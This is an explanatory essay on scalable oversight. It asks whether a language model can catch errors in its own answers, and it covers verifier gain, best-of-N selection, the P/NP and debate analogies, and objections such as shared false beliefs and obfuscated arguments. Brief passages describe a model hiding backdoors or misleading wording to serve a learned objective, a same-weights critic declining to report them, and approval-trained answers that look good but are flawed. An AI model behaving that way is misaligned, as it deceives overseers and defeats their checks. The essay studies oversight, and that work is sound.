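# Is checking easier than answering? The generation–verification gap as an argument for letting a model criticise its own work

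## The argument and how to measure it

Same-model critique means having a language model review answers that it wrote itself. Developers use language models to write code, summarise documents and operate other software, and the models now produce more than the available people can read. This is part of a wider problem that researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a model on tasks where people find it hard to judge the result. One response is to have a model do some of the judging, and the most convenient model to use is often the one that did the work.

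The generator (called the policy in reinforcement learning) is the model that writes the answer under review. A critic writes comments that point out flaws, while a verifier gives only a verdict or a score. In same-model critique, the critic or verifier either has the generator's weights or was trained from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the weights.

It is not obvious that a model can usefully criticise its own work, because a reviewer with the same weights as the generator has the same gaps in its knowledge. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), who trained critics at OpenAI, acknowledged in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model that understood a flaw in its answer could perhaps have avoided it. They replied that "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them", and compared this to the distinction between P and NP in the theory of computation. P is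 the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists expect NP to be the larger class, though nobody has proved it.

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. On many tasks, telling that a given answer is wrong is easier than producing a right one.
2. This advantage survives when the answer is the model's own, so the model can detect some errors that it could not avoid.
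3. The model reports those errors in a form that a human overseer can act on.
4. The overseer would have missed some of the errors that the model reports.
5. So same-model critique adds oversight.

The conclusion is only that a human with the critic does better than a human alone. Whether the critic could ever replace the human remains open. That improvement may still not follow, because a model may accept its own work uncritically even when the task is easy to check in principle, and a verifier may correctly reject an answer without giving a reason anyone could use.

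### Three arrangements under one name

"The same model" covers setups that differ in the reviewer's input and training. A user can ask for the review in the conversation where the model produced the answer, so the reviewer's input includes the original instructions, any earlier reasoning, and the answer as one of the model's own turns. A user can also paste the answer into a new conversation, where the weights are the same but the answer no longer appears as one of the model's own turns. A developer can also turn the generator's checkpoint into a critic by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples.

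The layout of a conversation can by itself change how a model rates its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated them. When the fixes were presented in a new conversation as part of the user's message, a randomly chosen working fix outscored a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix within one turn. Stating in the prompt that the model had written the fix did not produce the effect.

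A fresh conversation does not always help much, though. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model look for them. The F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of comments that hit one, was 28.6% for a review in a new session and 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only a second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. The result deserves limited weight because it comes from one author's preprint, whose records are transcriptions with no raw model output behind them, but it is still a reason not to assume that findings from one review setup apply to another.

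Fine-tuning changes the argument more deeply. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both answer and criticise, reasoning that the two roles would then be equally capable and the critic should have access to any mistake the answering model "knows about". But the training data also contained thousands of flaws that people had found and described. Such a critic's success is partly due to their work, and does not show that checking was easier than answering before the training.

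### Where errors come from

How well the argument applies to an error depends on how the error arose. Sometimes the model has mastered a procedure but slips in carrying it out, as when it gets a digit wrong in the sum of two six-digit numbers (one of the test tasks that Saunders and colleagues built). Redoing the sum is no easier than doing it, but if slips occur at random, a second pass will catch most of them, because the model would have to slip again at the same digit to miss one. Critique can therefore work on these errors even though checking is no easier than answering, as long as the mistakes on the two passes are independent.

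The argument is strongest for failures of search, where the model could recognise a good answer but did not find one. Another of their tasks, 3-SAT, is to find values that make every clause true in a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The generator has to satisfy all the clauses at once, whereas the critic only has to name one that fails.

The original puzzle remains when an error comes from a false belief, because the generator and verifier share that belief. If training has left the wrong year for a treaty in the weights, the generator writes that year and a verifier with the same weights accepts it. Checking again, even in a new conversation, does not help unless the verifier can look up the date.

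Other flaws are intentional, such as a hidden backdoor in a program or a summary worded to mislead because doing so serves an objective the model acquired in training. The generator has all the information needed to describe such a flaw, but a critic with the same weights may well have the same objective, and therefore the same reason not to report it.

A single wrong answer can come from several of these sources, and a benchmark rarely identifies them. Success on 3-SAT is evidence about failures of search, but not about treaty dates or backdoors.

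### False acceptance and verifier gain

Three numbers describe how a verifier that replies only "correct" or "incorrect" performs with a given generator: the generator's accuracy p, which is the share of its answers that are right; the share t of right answers that the verifier accepts; and the share f of wrong answers that it accepts. The false acceptance rate, f, matters most for oversight, because each false acceptance passes on a wrong answer as approved. False acceptances can also account for most of a verifier's mistakes. When models checked their own answers to questions about medical images in the tests described in *Verification Mirage* (2026), the adjusted odds of a mistaken verdict were about 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

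Verifier gain is the accuracy of the answers that the verifier accepts, minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use it to compare pairs of generators and verifiers. It follows from p, t and f in a few steps. Among all answers, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), and

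gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p.

Over a common denominator the numerator becomes pt − p²t − p(1 − p)f. The first two terms equal p(1 − p)t, which leaves

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The denominator is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, so it is positive whenever the verifier accepts anything. The factor p(1 − p) is positive unless the generator is always right or always wrong. The sign of the gain therefore depends only on t − f. Both lenient and harsh verifiers can help if they accept right answers more often than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the same difference matters in an idealised mathematical model of training on a verifier's verdicts, where accuracy rises if t exceeds f, stays the same on average if they are equal, and falls if f is larger.

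Suppose a generator gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones (p = 0.6, t = 0.9, f = 0.5). The verifier accepts 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are right. This is a gain of about 13 points, which matches the formula: 0.24 × 0.4 / 0.74 ≈ 0.13. If f rises to 0.9, the verifier accepts 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted answers are right, the same as without the verifier. Because it now accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, using it is equivalent to discarding a tenth of the answers at random.

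Comparing how often a model's answers and verdicts are correct can badly mislead as a test of the argument, because the verdicts can be correct more often even when they don't help pick out right answers. Suppose the questions are hard, so that p = 0.2, and let t = 0.1 and f = 0.15. Out of 100 answers, the verifier correctly rejects 68 of the 80 wrong ones and correctly accepts 2 of the 20 right ones, so 70% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 20% of the generator's answers. But only 2 of the 14 answers it accepts are right, which is about 14% and worse than picking an answer at random. Most of its verdicts are correct only because it rejects nearly every answer and most answers are wrong. A verifier that rejected all 100 would be correct 80% of the time.

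### From verdicts to the generation–verification gap

Gain compares the accepted answers with all the answers. The generation–verification gap is the improvement from selecting among a model's answers by its own verdicts instead of taking one at random. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team from Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and Amazon, defines it generally as the average quality of the generator's answers when weighted by the verifier's scores, minus their unweighted average quality. In the paper's example, three of five answers to an arithmetic problem are right. The verifier accepts two right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points. The paper also shows that the gap must be positive if, on every question, better answers get higher weights. For yes-or-no verdicts, that condition is again t > f, but it must hold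 on each question.

The relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so the absolute gap would make even a perfect verifier look useless.

A common way to measure the gap is best-of-N selection, which means drawing N answers to a question, keeping the one the verifier scores highest, and comparing its quality with that of a single draw. Saunders and colleagues used N = 2 for their main results. With two answers, the verifier can make a difference only when one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). In that case a random choice would be right half the time, while a verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts, with ties broken at random, is right with probability ½ + (t − f)/2. The gap is therefore p(1 − p)(t − f), the numerator of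 the gain formula. For p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the gap is 9.6 points, compared with 24 for a perfect verifier.

Drawing more answers raises the success rate, up to a ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the exact rate for a system that draws N answers, submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, and fails if it accepts none. If A is the accuracy of accepted answers and s is the share of answers accepted, the rate is A × (1 − (1 − s)^N). In the running example, one draw gives 54%, two give 68% and three give 72%, with a ceiling of 73%. One draw does worse than the generator's 60% because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and the system has no other to submit. If the verifier gives fine-grained scores and the system keeps the top-scoring answer, the ceiling is the accuracy of the very highest-scoring answers, which may be higher or lower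 than the average for accepted answers. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without N and the selection rule.

Best-of-N also has the advantage of comparing answers to the same question, which is one reason Saunders and colleagues chose it. Pooled figures can overstate how well a verifier judges answers if it only detects which questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. The verifier accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. Across the whole set, 60% of answers are right (p = 0.6), but 90% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 30 points. On any one question, however, all N answers get the same verdict, so the choice among them is random and the gap is zero. This verifier could still help an overseer find the questions that deserve attention, but it could not help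 anyone choose between answers to the same question.

### Why oversight needs more than gain

Both measures compare the verifier with the generator. In oversight, a person also checks the answers, so the critic's value depends on how many errors it catches that the person misses. In an invented example, a human reviewer misses 50 of 100 wrong answers and a critic flags 40 of the 100. If the critic's catches are independent of the human's, it flags 40% of the 50 errors the human missed, adding 20 catches. If both tend to find the same glaring errors, perhaps 35 of the critic's 40 flags fall on answers the human already caught, and the critic adds 5. In the worst case it adds none. The critic's false acceptance rate (60%) and its gain are the same in all three cases.

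Saunders and colleagues found evidence that a model's critiques can help people catch flaws they would otherwise miss. They asked contractors to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other contractors found the intended flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with eight model-written critiques, so the critiques recovered about a quarter of what people would have missed. Because people wrote those summaries, the result supports the claim that a critic can notice what a human overlooks, but it doesn't test whether a critic can notice its own mistakes. Readers also criticised 54% of the model's own summaries without help and 78% with it, but those summaries had no planted flaws against which to judge whether the additional criticisms mattered.

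Language models, at least, tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a follow-up that reuses the 150 planted errors, Song (2026) found that two fresh-session reviews by the generator's own model caught 42.7% of them. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised the share to 56.7%, so different models seem to miss partly different errors. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, so greater skill may explain some of the difference.

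The overseer also needs to know what the flaw is, since a score of 3 out of 10 does not show where a 2,000-line program goes wrong. The discriminator–critique gap is the difference between a model's ability to tell that an answer is flawed and its ability to state the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measure this gap with best-of-N too. They select answers once by the verifier's score and once by the severity of the flaw that the critic names, after a human has confirmed that the flaw is real. False alarms also take up the overseer's attention. In Song's fresh-session reviews, the model made an average of 4.5 comments per item, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Some of the others may have identified real flaws that nobody planted, but a reader has to check them all to find out.

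Shared misses are harder to deal with because they can corrupt the measurement. Where no answer key exists, researchers rely on people to label answers as right or wrong, and Saunders and colleagues warn that this is especially troublesome if people miss flaws systematically rather than at random. If both the human and the critic miss an error, the answer is recorded as right and the critic is scored as correct for accepting it.

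## The case that a model can catch errors it could not avoid

If errors are easier to recognise than to avoid, a model might catch many of its own. Saunders and colleagues thought a model might be able to identify and criticise all of its errors. They therefore measured how often a model's poor answers received a helpful critique from the same model. The higher that share, the easier it is to help people evaluate the answers.

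Training one model in both roles also helps by keeping the critic as capable as the generator. This matters because a generator trained on human approval may learn to write answers that look good to people but contain flaws that people systematically miss. A much weaker critic would probably miss those flaws too, and it would fall further behind each time developers improved the generator. But equal capability does not explain why the critic should succeed where the generator failed, so the explanation must be some difference between the two tasks.

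### Leike and Christiano on evaluation

Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, generalised the reply. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he listed "Evaluation is easier than generation" among five reasons for optimism about OpenAI's plans, and claimed that this also holds for alignment research. He gave everyday examples in a talk two months later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and a shopper can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. He conceded some exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine.

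Evaluation is easy in the everyday examples partly because the evaluator already has a standard to judge by. The rules of the game determine who is winning, and the shopper's own preferences determine which phone is better for her. A model reviewing its own code has no comparable standard unless it can run the code. Leike has elsewhere said it is an open question how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world.

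His main example is closer to oversight. If a model writes an entire code base, people will struggle to find the subtle bugs in it. But if another model points to a line and gives an input on which that line fails, a person can check that claim. Confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it, and finding a bug may be easier than writing code without bugs. The first claim is more certain, but it only helps once a critic has found the bug, so the case for letting a model criticise its own work also depends on the second.

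Leike sorts tasks into levels. At level one, people can evaluate the result unaided. At level two, they need an assistant, which developers train only on level-one tasks. Writing a large code base is a level-two task, because people cannot find all of its bugs but can confirm each bug that an assistant reports. If alignment research is also level two, models could produce research without any flaw that people would recognize once someone pointed it out. Leike acknowledges that trust becomes a problem at higher levels, where the assistants do work that people cannot evaluate directly.

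Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has defended the principle from experience of research and development, where he finds checking much easier than generating in virtually every field. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay that contrasts its author's views with his, attributes to him the stronger intuition that checking solutions is generally easy in some sense. The difference matters because a generation–verification gap requires only that checking be easier than generating, while an overseer who relies on the checks needs them to be easy enough to get right. Checking a design for a new kind of reactor, for example, could be much easier than producing it and still be too hard for anyone to do reliably.

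### The analogy behind debate

Saunders and colleagues take a more elaborate version of the comparison with P and NP from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei. In that proposal, called debate, models argue against each other and a human judges. The analogy treats the human as a computer limited to quick calculations and the model as one with unlimited power, in order to work out which problems the human can settle with the model's help.

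If developers train a model to imitate people's solutions, it learns to solve only what people can solve, which corresponds to P. If people grade the model's solutions instead, they only have to check them, which corresponds to NP. Adding a critic extends the range again. An answer now counts as good if nobody can raise an objection to it that the human would recognise as valid. Problems of the form "there is an answer such that every objection to it fails" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Objections to objections lead to the third level, and each further round adds another. The full debate scheme reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

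At every level, the human only has to recognise whether the last objection is valid. The critic can also share the generator's weights without any disadvantage, because the analogy gives every model unlimited power and therefore the ability to find any flaw. Whether real models have that ability is in doubt. The analogy supports the claim that good critiques would greatly extend human judgement, but whether a trained model can find the flaws in its own work depends on more specific mechanisms.

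### Flaws with short proofs

Some wrong answers come with a short proof that they are wrong. The 3-SAT task is the standard example. Take four variables, a, b, c and d, each of which is true or false, and seven clauses:

1. not a, or b, or c
2. not a, or b, or not c
3. not a, or not b, or d
4. not a, or not b, or not d
5. a, or not b, or c
6. a, or b, or d
7. a, or not c, or not d

If the generator starts by making a true, clauses 1 and 2 force b to be true, whatever the value of c. Clause 3 then requires d to be true, and clause 4 requires it to be false. So a has to be false, which satisfies the first four clauses. Making b true then forces c to be true (clause 5) and d to be false (clause 7), and all seven clauses hold. The only other assignment that works, out of 16, has a, b and c false and d true.

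Checking takes much less reasoning. If the generator had answered that a, b and d are true and c is false, a critic could go down the list and stop at clause 4, where all three alternatives fail. It would report that clause 4 is not satisfied. A person could confirm this by checking three values, without looking at the other clauses or knowing how to solve the puzzle.

The difference in difficulty between solving and checking grows with the size of the problem. The example in Saunders and colleagues' paper has nine variables, which allow 512 assignments, while 50 variables allow more than a thousand trillion. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but in the worst case the time taken by every known algorithm still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Checking an assignment takes time proportional to the number of clauses.

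This mechanism covers failures of search and slips that leave visible evidence, such as an input that crashes a program. The overseer can inspect the evidence instead of having to trust the critic. An intentional flaw can also have a short proof, such as the input that triggers a backdoor, but if the critic and the generator have the same objective, supplying that proof does not further it.

Saunders and colleagues treat recognising errors and verifying solutions as equivalent, and in 3-SAT both are easy. The two differ on other tasks, such as summarisation, where one missing event proves that a summary is incomplete, but confirming that nothing is missing requires checking the whole source. A critic may therefore be reliable when it reports a flaw, even if its failure to report one is only weak evidence that there are none.

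### Comparing finished attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the puzzle above, a model that starts by writing "a = true" cannot reach a correct answer unless it revises that choice. A verifier receives the whole answer, including the consequences of the first choice. Given several answers, it can also compare attempts that began differently.

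Saunders and colleagues call the resulting gap computational, meaning that a generator can narrow it by drawing more answers and rejecting those it judges flawed. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A perfect verifier would therefore raise the success rate from 10% to about 88% without changing the model's weights. The improvement depends on the right answer appearing among the attempts. A model that already tries and abandons several approaches before it answers gets part of this benefit on its own, so a separate verifier adds less.

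The mechanism covers only failures of search. Saunders and colleagues show how much the gap depends on the task using hash functions, which turn any data into a short string by a fixed recipe. Computing a hash may involve no gap, because there is nothing to search for and the obvious check is to compute the hash again. Inverting a hash, which means finding data that produce a given string, may involve a very large gap, because the generator has to search through an enormous number of possibilities while the verifier runs the recipe once on the proposed data and compares the result.

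### Judging one step at a time

A long argument can be hard to construct even when each of its steps is easy to check. A reviewer in a fresh context can take two adjacent lines and check whether the second follows from the first. For example, it can find the error in the step from 3x + 6 = 21 to 3x = 27 without knowing the writer's plan.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a reasoning problem as a network of statements, with an arrow from one statement to another wherever the inference is valid. A solution is a path of arrows from the premises to the conclusion. The generator has to find such a path, while the verifier only has to check that a proposed path starts at the premises, ends at the conclusion and uses only arrows that exist. The verifier can make all these checks at once.

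Checking a path suits the transformer, the network behind current language models, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers and processes all positions in parallel. Drawing on earlier theory, Feng and colleagues relate what a transformer can compute in one pass to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Checking a path is in TC⁰, but finding one is as hard as any problem in a larger class called NL, or in P if some inferences need several premises at once. A single pass therefore cannot find paths in general unless these classes turn out to be the same as TC⁰, and most theorists believe they are different.

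However, this comparison is between single passes. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token, so it can find paths that one pass could not. For such a model, generation is possible but takes more work than verification. The theorem also covers only what a transformer with suitable weights could do, and training may not produce those weights. It further assumes that the verifier has the right arrows. If training has left a false inference in the weights, the verifier will approve every path that uses it.

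Local checking also catches random slips. If a model gets 2% of steps wrong, only 36% of its 50-step solutions will be free of slips. Suppose the model then judges each step, again with a 2% error rate, and rejects any solution in which it judges a step to be wrong. If its errors on the two passes are independent, it will accept about 14% of the solutions, and 98% of those will be right. However, it will also reject nearly two thirds of the right solutions, because one false alarm in 50 judgements is enough to reject a solution.

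Feng and colleagues found some reason to doubt that a model is the best reviewer of its own work. They had three small models from different developers each choose among answers to mathematics problems, both its own and those of the other two. For most of the models, answers improved most when another model chose among them. The models ranked each answer by the probability they assigned to its text and did not judge the steps separately, so the result does not directly test the argument about paths.

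### Recognising what one cannot recall

A model has to rank the right answer above every alternative to recall a fact, but to recognise it, the model only has to judge one candidate, which it can also use as a clue. Suppose a user asks who composed a certain opera of the 1780s, and the model names someone born in 1810. The question alone may not have led the model to retrieve the composer's dates, but a verifier that has the name in its input can use it to retrieve the date of birth and detect the contradiction.

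These errors fall between slips and false beliefs, because the model's weights contain enough information to reject the answer, but the model did not use that information when generating it. No theorem supports this mechanism, and its strength depends on how training stored the facts.

Saunders and colleagues similarly argue that criticising a poor plot is easier than writing a good story. They also give an example of the discriminator–critique gap. People can tell cats from dogs at a glance but may struggle to explain why a particular photograph shows a cat rather than a dog.

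### Verifying without being able to generate

One might still suspect that the two abilities cannot come apart within a single network, so that a model which learned to recognise right answers would also learn to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this need not happen, even for a kind of verifier that uses the same probabilities for both tasks. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the model from which training started. The score of answer y to question x is

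r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the trained model's probability, π_ref is the starting model's probability and β is a positive constant. Since a higher score for an answer means a higher probability of writing it, such a verifier would seem to have to become a good generator.

The proof constructs a counterexample.

1. Take the starting model and multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), where δ is any positive number.
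2. Leave the incorrect answers alone, then divide all the probabilities by the same amount so that they add up to 1.
3. Every correct answer now scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one, so the verifier ranks them perfectly.
4. The total probability of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β).

If the starting model has a one in a billion chance of solving a problem and the factor is 10, the perfect verifier has at most a one in 100 million chance of solving it. The factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, because any positive δ gives a perfect ranking.

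Razin and colleagues then looked for the same separation in a trained model. Their task used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They generated networks of ten points and paired a valid route through each with an invalid one. After training on 1,000 labelled pairs, a model with about a billion parameters ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of 200 new pairs. When they had the same model write a route for each network, none was valid, even for the networks in its training data.

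This is strong evidence that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate, but the set-up differs from same-model critique in several ways. The model was trained on routes labelled valid or invalid, so the experiment does not show that a model can tell them apart before such training. The model also judged routes that the researchers had supplied. Its own routes were all wrong, so a verifier could have warned an overseer to reject them but would have had no correct route to select, and the generation–verification gap on that sample would have been zero. A random route through a network of this density would fail at about six of its ten steps. If the invalid routes resembled random ones, they were easier to reject than the near misses that a competent generator produces.

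On natural tasks, a verifier can also learn the wrong cues. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and the models picked the right solution in 97% of new pairs from the same data set. On another set of mathematics problems, with differently worded solutions, they were right on 51.5% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Explicit reward models, which compute the score from the network's internal representation of the answer, reached 98.8% on the second set after training on the same data from the same starting models. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit models relying more on the particular words in an answer.

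## The case that checking is not easier in general

The claim that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid relies heavily on the comparison with P and NP. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this comparison cannot support a general rule. NP includes, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if those problems are harder to solve than to check, the same need not be true of problems outside NP.

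The discussion under the post extends this to everyday life. People tend to delegate work whose results they can judge, because it is the easiest to specify and pay for, so their experience makes checking look easier than it is in general.

### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample comes from the theory of computation. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, since one that prints a word and then stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

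Checking can be harder than generating because a generator can choose a case it understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever it receives. One commenter gives the example of a pile of sand. Anyone can make one that is clearly more than 6 inches tall, but judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall".

Several commenters object that the example changes the meaning of "verify". For problems in NP, the checker receives a proof along with the claim. If the generator had to supply a proof that its program halts, checking would be mechanical, and an overseer could reject any program without an easy-to-follow proof. Many websites similarly let users format comments with a few simple symbols but not with HTML, because it is hard to tell whether arbitrary HTML is harmless.

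An overseer who sends back whatever is hard to follow keeps the false acceptance rate low, but also rejects complicated correct answers. This policy doesn't help with a program that looks simple but contains a hidden trick, because the overseer sees no reason to send it back.

### When the critic sees only its own model's answers

A same-model critic only has to judge programs its own generator wrote, not arbitrary ones. If the generator writes only programs it can analyse, a critic with the same weights should be able to analyse them too. When a question has only one right answer, the critic can also answer it from scratch and compare, so checking need not be harder than answering.

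This reply fails when the answer depends on information that the critic lacks. Suppose a model is asked for a large semiprime, which is the product of two primes. A generator with a calculator can pick two 300-digit primes at random and multiply them, but a critic that sees only the product would have to factor it, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time on existing computers. Sharing the generator's weights doesn't help the critic, because the randomly chosen primes are not stored in them. The generator can solve this by supplying the primes. A critic that reviews the answer in the original conversation may already have them in its input, but one that receives only the answer in a new conversation does not.

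The reply also covers the answers that least need review. In the halting example, the generator can choose an easy program. When a user asks for a payroll system, the user has chosen the task, and the generator may have to write code whose behaviour it cannot fully predict. Errors are likely to be most common in such code, and the critic can no longer count on understanding it.

If developers train the generator on the critic's approval, its answers also stop being a neutral sample, because training favours flawed answers that the critic accepts over those it rejects. Wentworth's critics and defenders discuss a similar problem in computer security, where an attacker needs only one unsafe input among all the possible ones. Writing secure software may therefore be easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure.

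The optimists answer that confirming a specific vulnerability is much easier, and one commenter asked for a counterexample. A sceptic replied that a lack of known examples proves little, because people would rarely notice the cases they could not verify, and suggested looking for counterexamples in an obfuscated C code contest. The first commenter answered that anyone who claims to have found a software vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack. This commenter had also looked at entries to a contest for underhanded C code, which hides malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and judged that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

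The claim that nothing is wrong is still hard to check. A critic can report bugs for the developers to fix until it finds no more, but the overseer then has to decide how much to trust its search. Even 3-SAT is no longer easy to check if the generator claims that a puzzle has no solution, because refuting that claim means finding a solution.

### Tasks that no complexity class describes

Wentworth gives a less formal argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be in ways he had never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these defects because buyers don't notice them. He thinks delegated alignment research would have the same problem, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

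A critic could help by telling the buyer what to look for, but it cannot supply information that nobody has collected. The discussion under the essay gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If the product fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether his part was at fault. Similarly, a biology paper may not contain enough information to show whether its result is true, however carefully a model reads it.

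Another commenter points out that choosing the best refrigerator is not a well-defined computational problem, so it cannot be a hard one. Complexity theory is therefore of little use for such tasks. This weakens Wentworth's use of the halting problem and the optimists' use of P and NP equally.

### Shared beliefs

A further objection concerns the critic rather than the task, and it applies even where checking is easy for someone with the right knowledge. A critic with the generator's weights has learned the same falsehoods, so it will accept the mistakes that follow from them.

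Suppose a model has learned the wrong argument order for a library function. It writes code with that order, and when it reviews the code, the call looks correct. If it writes a mock of the library to test the code, the mock will have the same mistake and the test will pass. Running the code with the real library would expose the error, but then the new information comes from the library, not the critic.

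A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of wrong answers that come from beliefs the critic shares, and suppose it accepts all of these. If it accepts a share f₀ of the other wrong answers, its false acceptance rate is

f = s + (1 − s)f₀.

For example, a generator might be right 60% of the time, with a critic that accepts 90% of right answers and has f₀ = 0.3. If the two share no false beliefs, the verifier gain is 22 points. If shared false beliefs account for half of the wrong answers, f rises to 0.65 and the gain falls to 7.5 points. Repeating the check doesn't help much. Requiring an answer to pass three checks, independent except for the shared beliefs, lowers f to 0.51, but it also lowers the share of right answers that pass to 73%, so the gain is still only about 8 points.

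Selecting among several answers can lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right year for a treaty in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong year in the rest, and its verifier scores the wrong year higher. If the verifier chooses between two attempts, the result is right only when both are right, which happens 9% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt, so the generation–verification gap is negative on this question.

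The argument is weaker when the model is unsure. A model that gives one year a 40% chance and two others 30% each may answer with the first, yet a critic with the same weights could correctly rate that answer as more likely wrong than right. The argument also does not apply when the generator failed to use knowledge that the critic retrieves. It is strongest for confident errors, and how common those are is an empirical question. If they are common and differ between models, verifiers should show own-error dependence, accepting their own wrong answers more often than those of other models.

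### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic may also know that an answer is wrong without being able to show why. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found this when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem.

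Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. In a slightly adapted version of the example, a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and argues as follows:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor from X up to its square root.
3. A number with no prime factor up to its square root is prime.

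The honest debater knows that claim 1 or claim 2 is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater doesn't know either. If each round splits the chosen range in two, there are 1,024 possible ranges after ten rounds. If only one of them contains a factor, and each is equally likely to be that one, an honest debater who guesses at each split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Otherwise, the judge checks the final claim and finds it true.

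Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in a primality test are much easier to find than factors. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

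Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano had around 30 claims after writing out less than half of one, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 20 at random will find the false step only 2% of the time. A judge who sees 20 correct steps therefore learns little about whether the argument is sound.

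A model criticising its own work can detect an error without being able to report it in a usable form. It can work out a different answer and correctly reject the original, but if it cannot name a false step, the overseer has only two conflicting answers to go on. The overseer would be in the same position if the model had wrongly rejected a sound argument.

The problem also undermines the analogy between debate and the polynomial hierarchy, because that analogy assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can solve only the problems in P, people can trust only conclusions in MA, a class similar to NP except that the checker may use random numbers. The critic would then add much less to what people can verify than the analogy suggested.

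### Replies from debate theory

One response is to require the whole argument in writing. In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters have to write out every step in a form people can judge. For a large program, that would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because an argument short enough for a model to check can become far too long for the model to write once people have to be able to check it.

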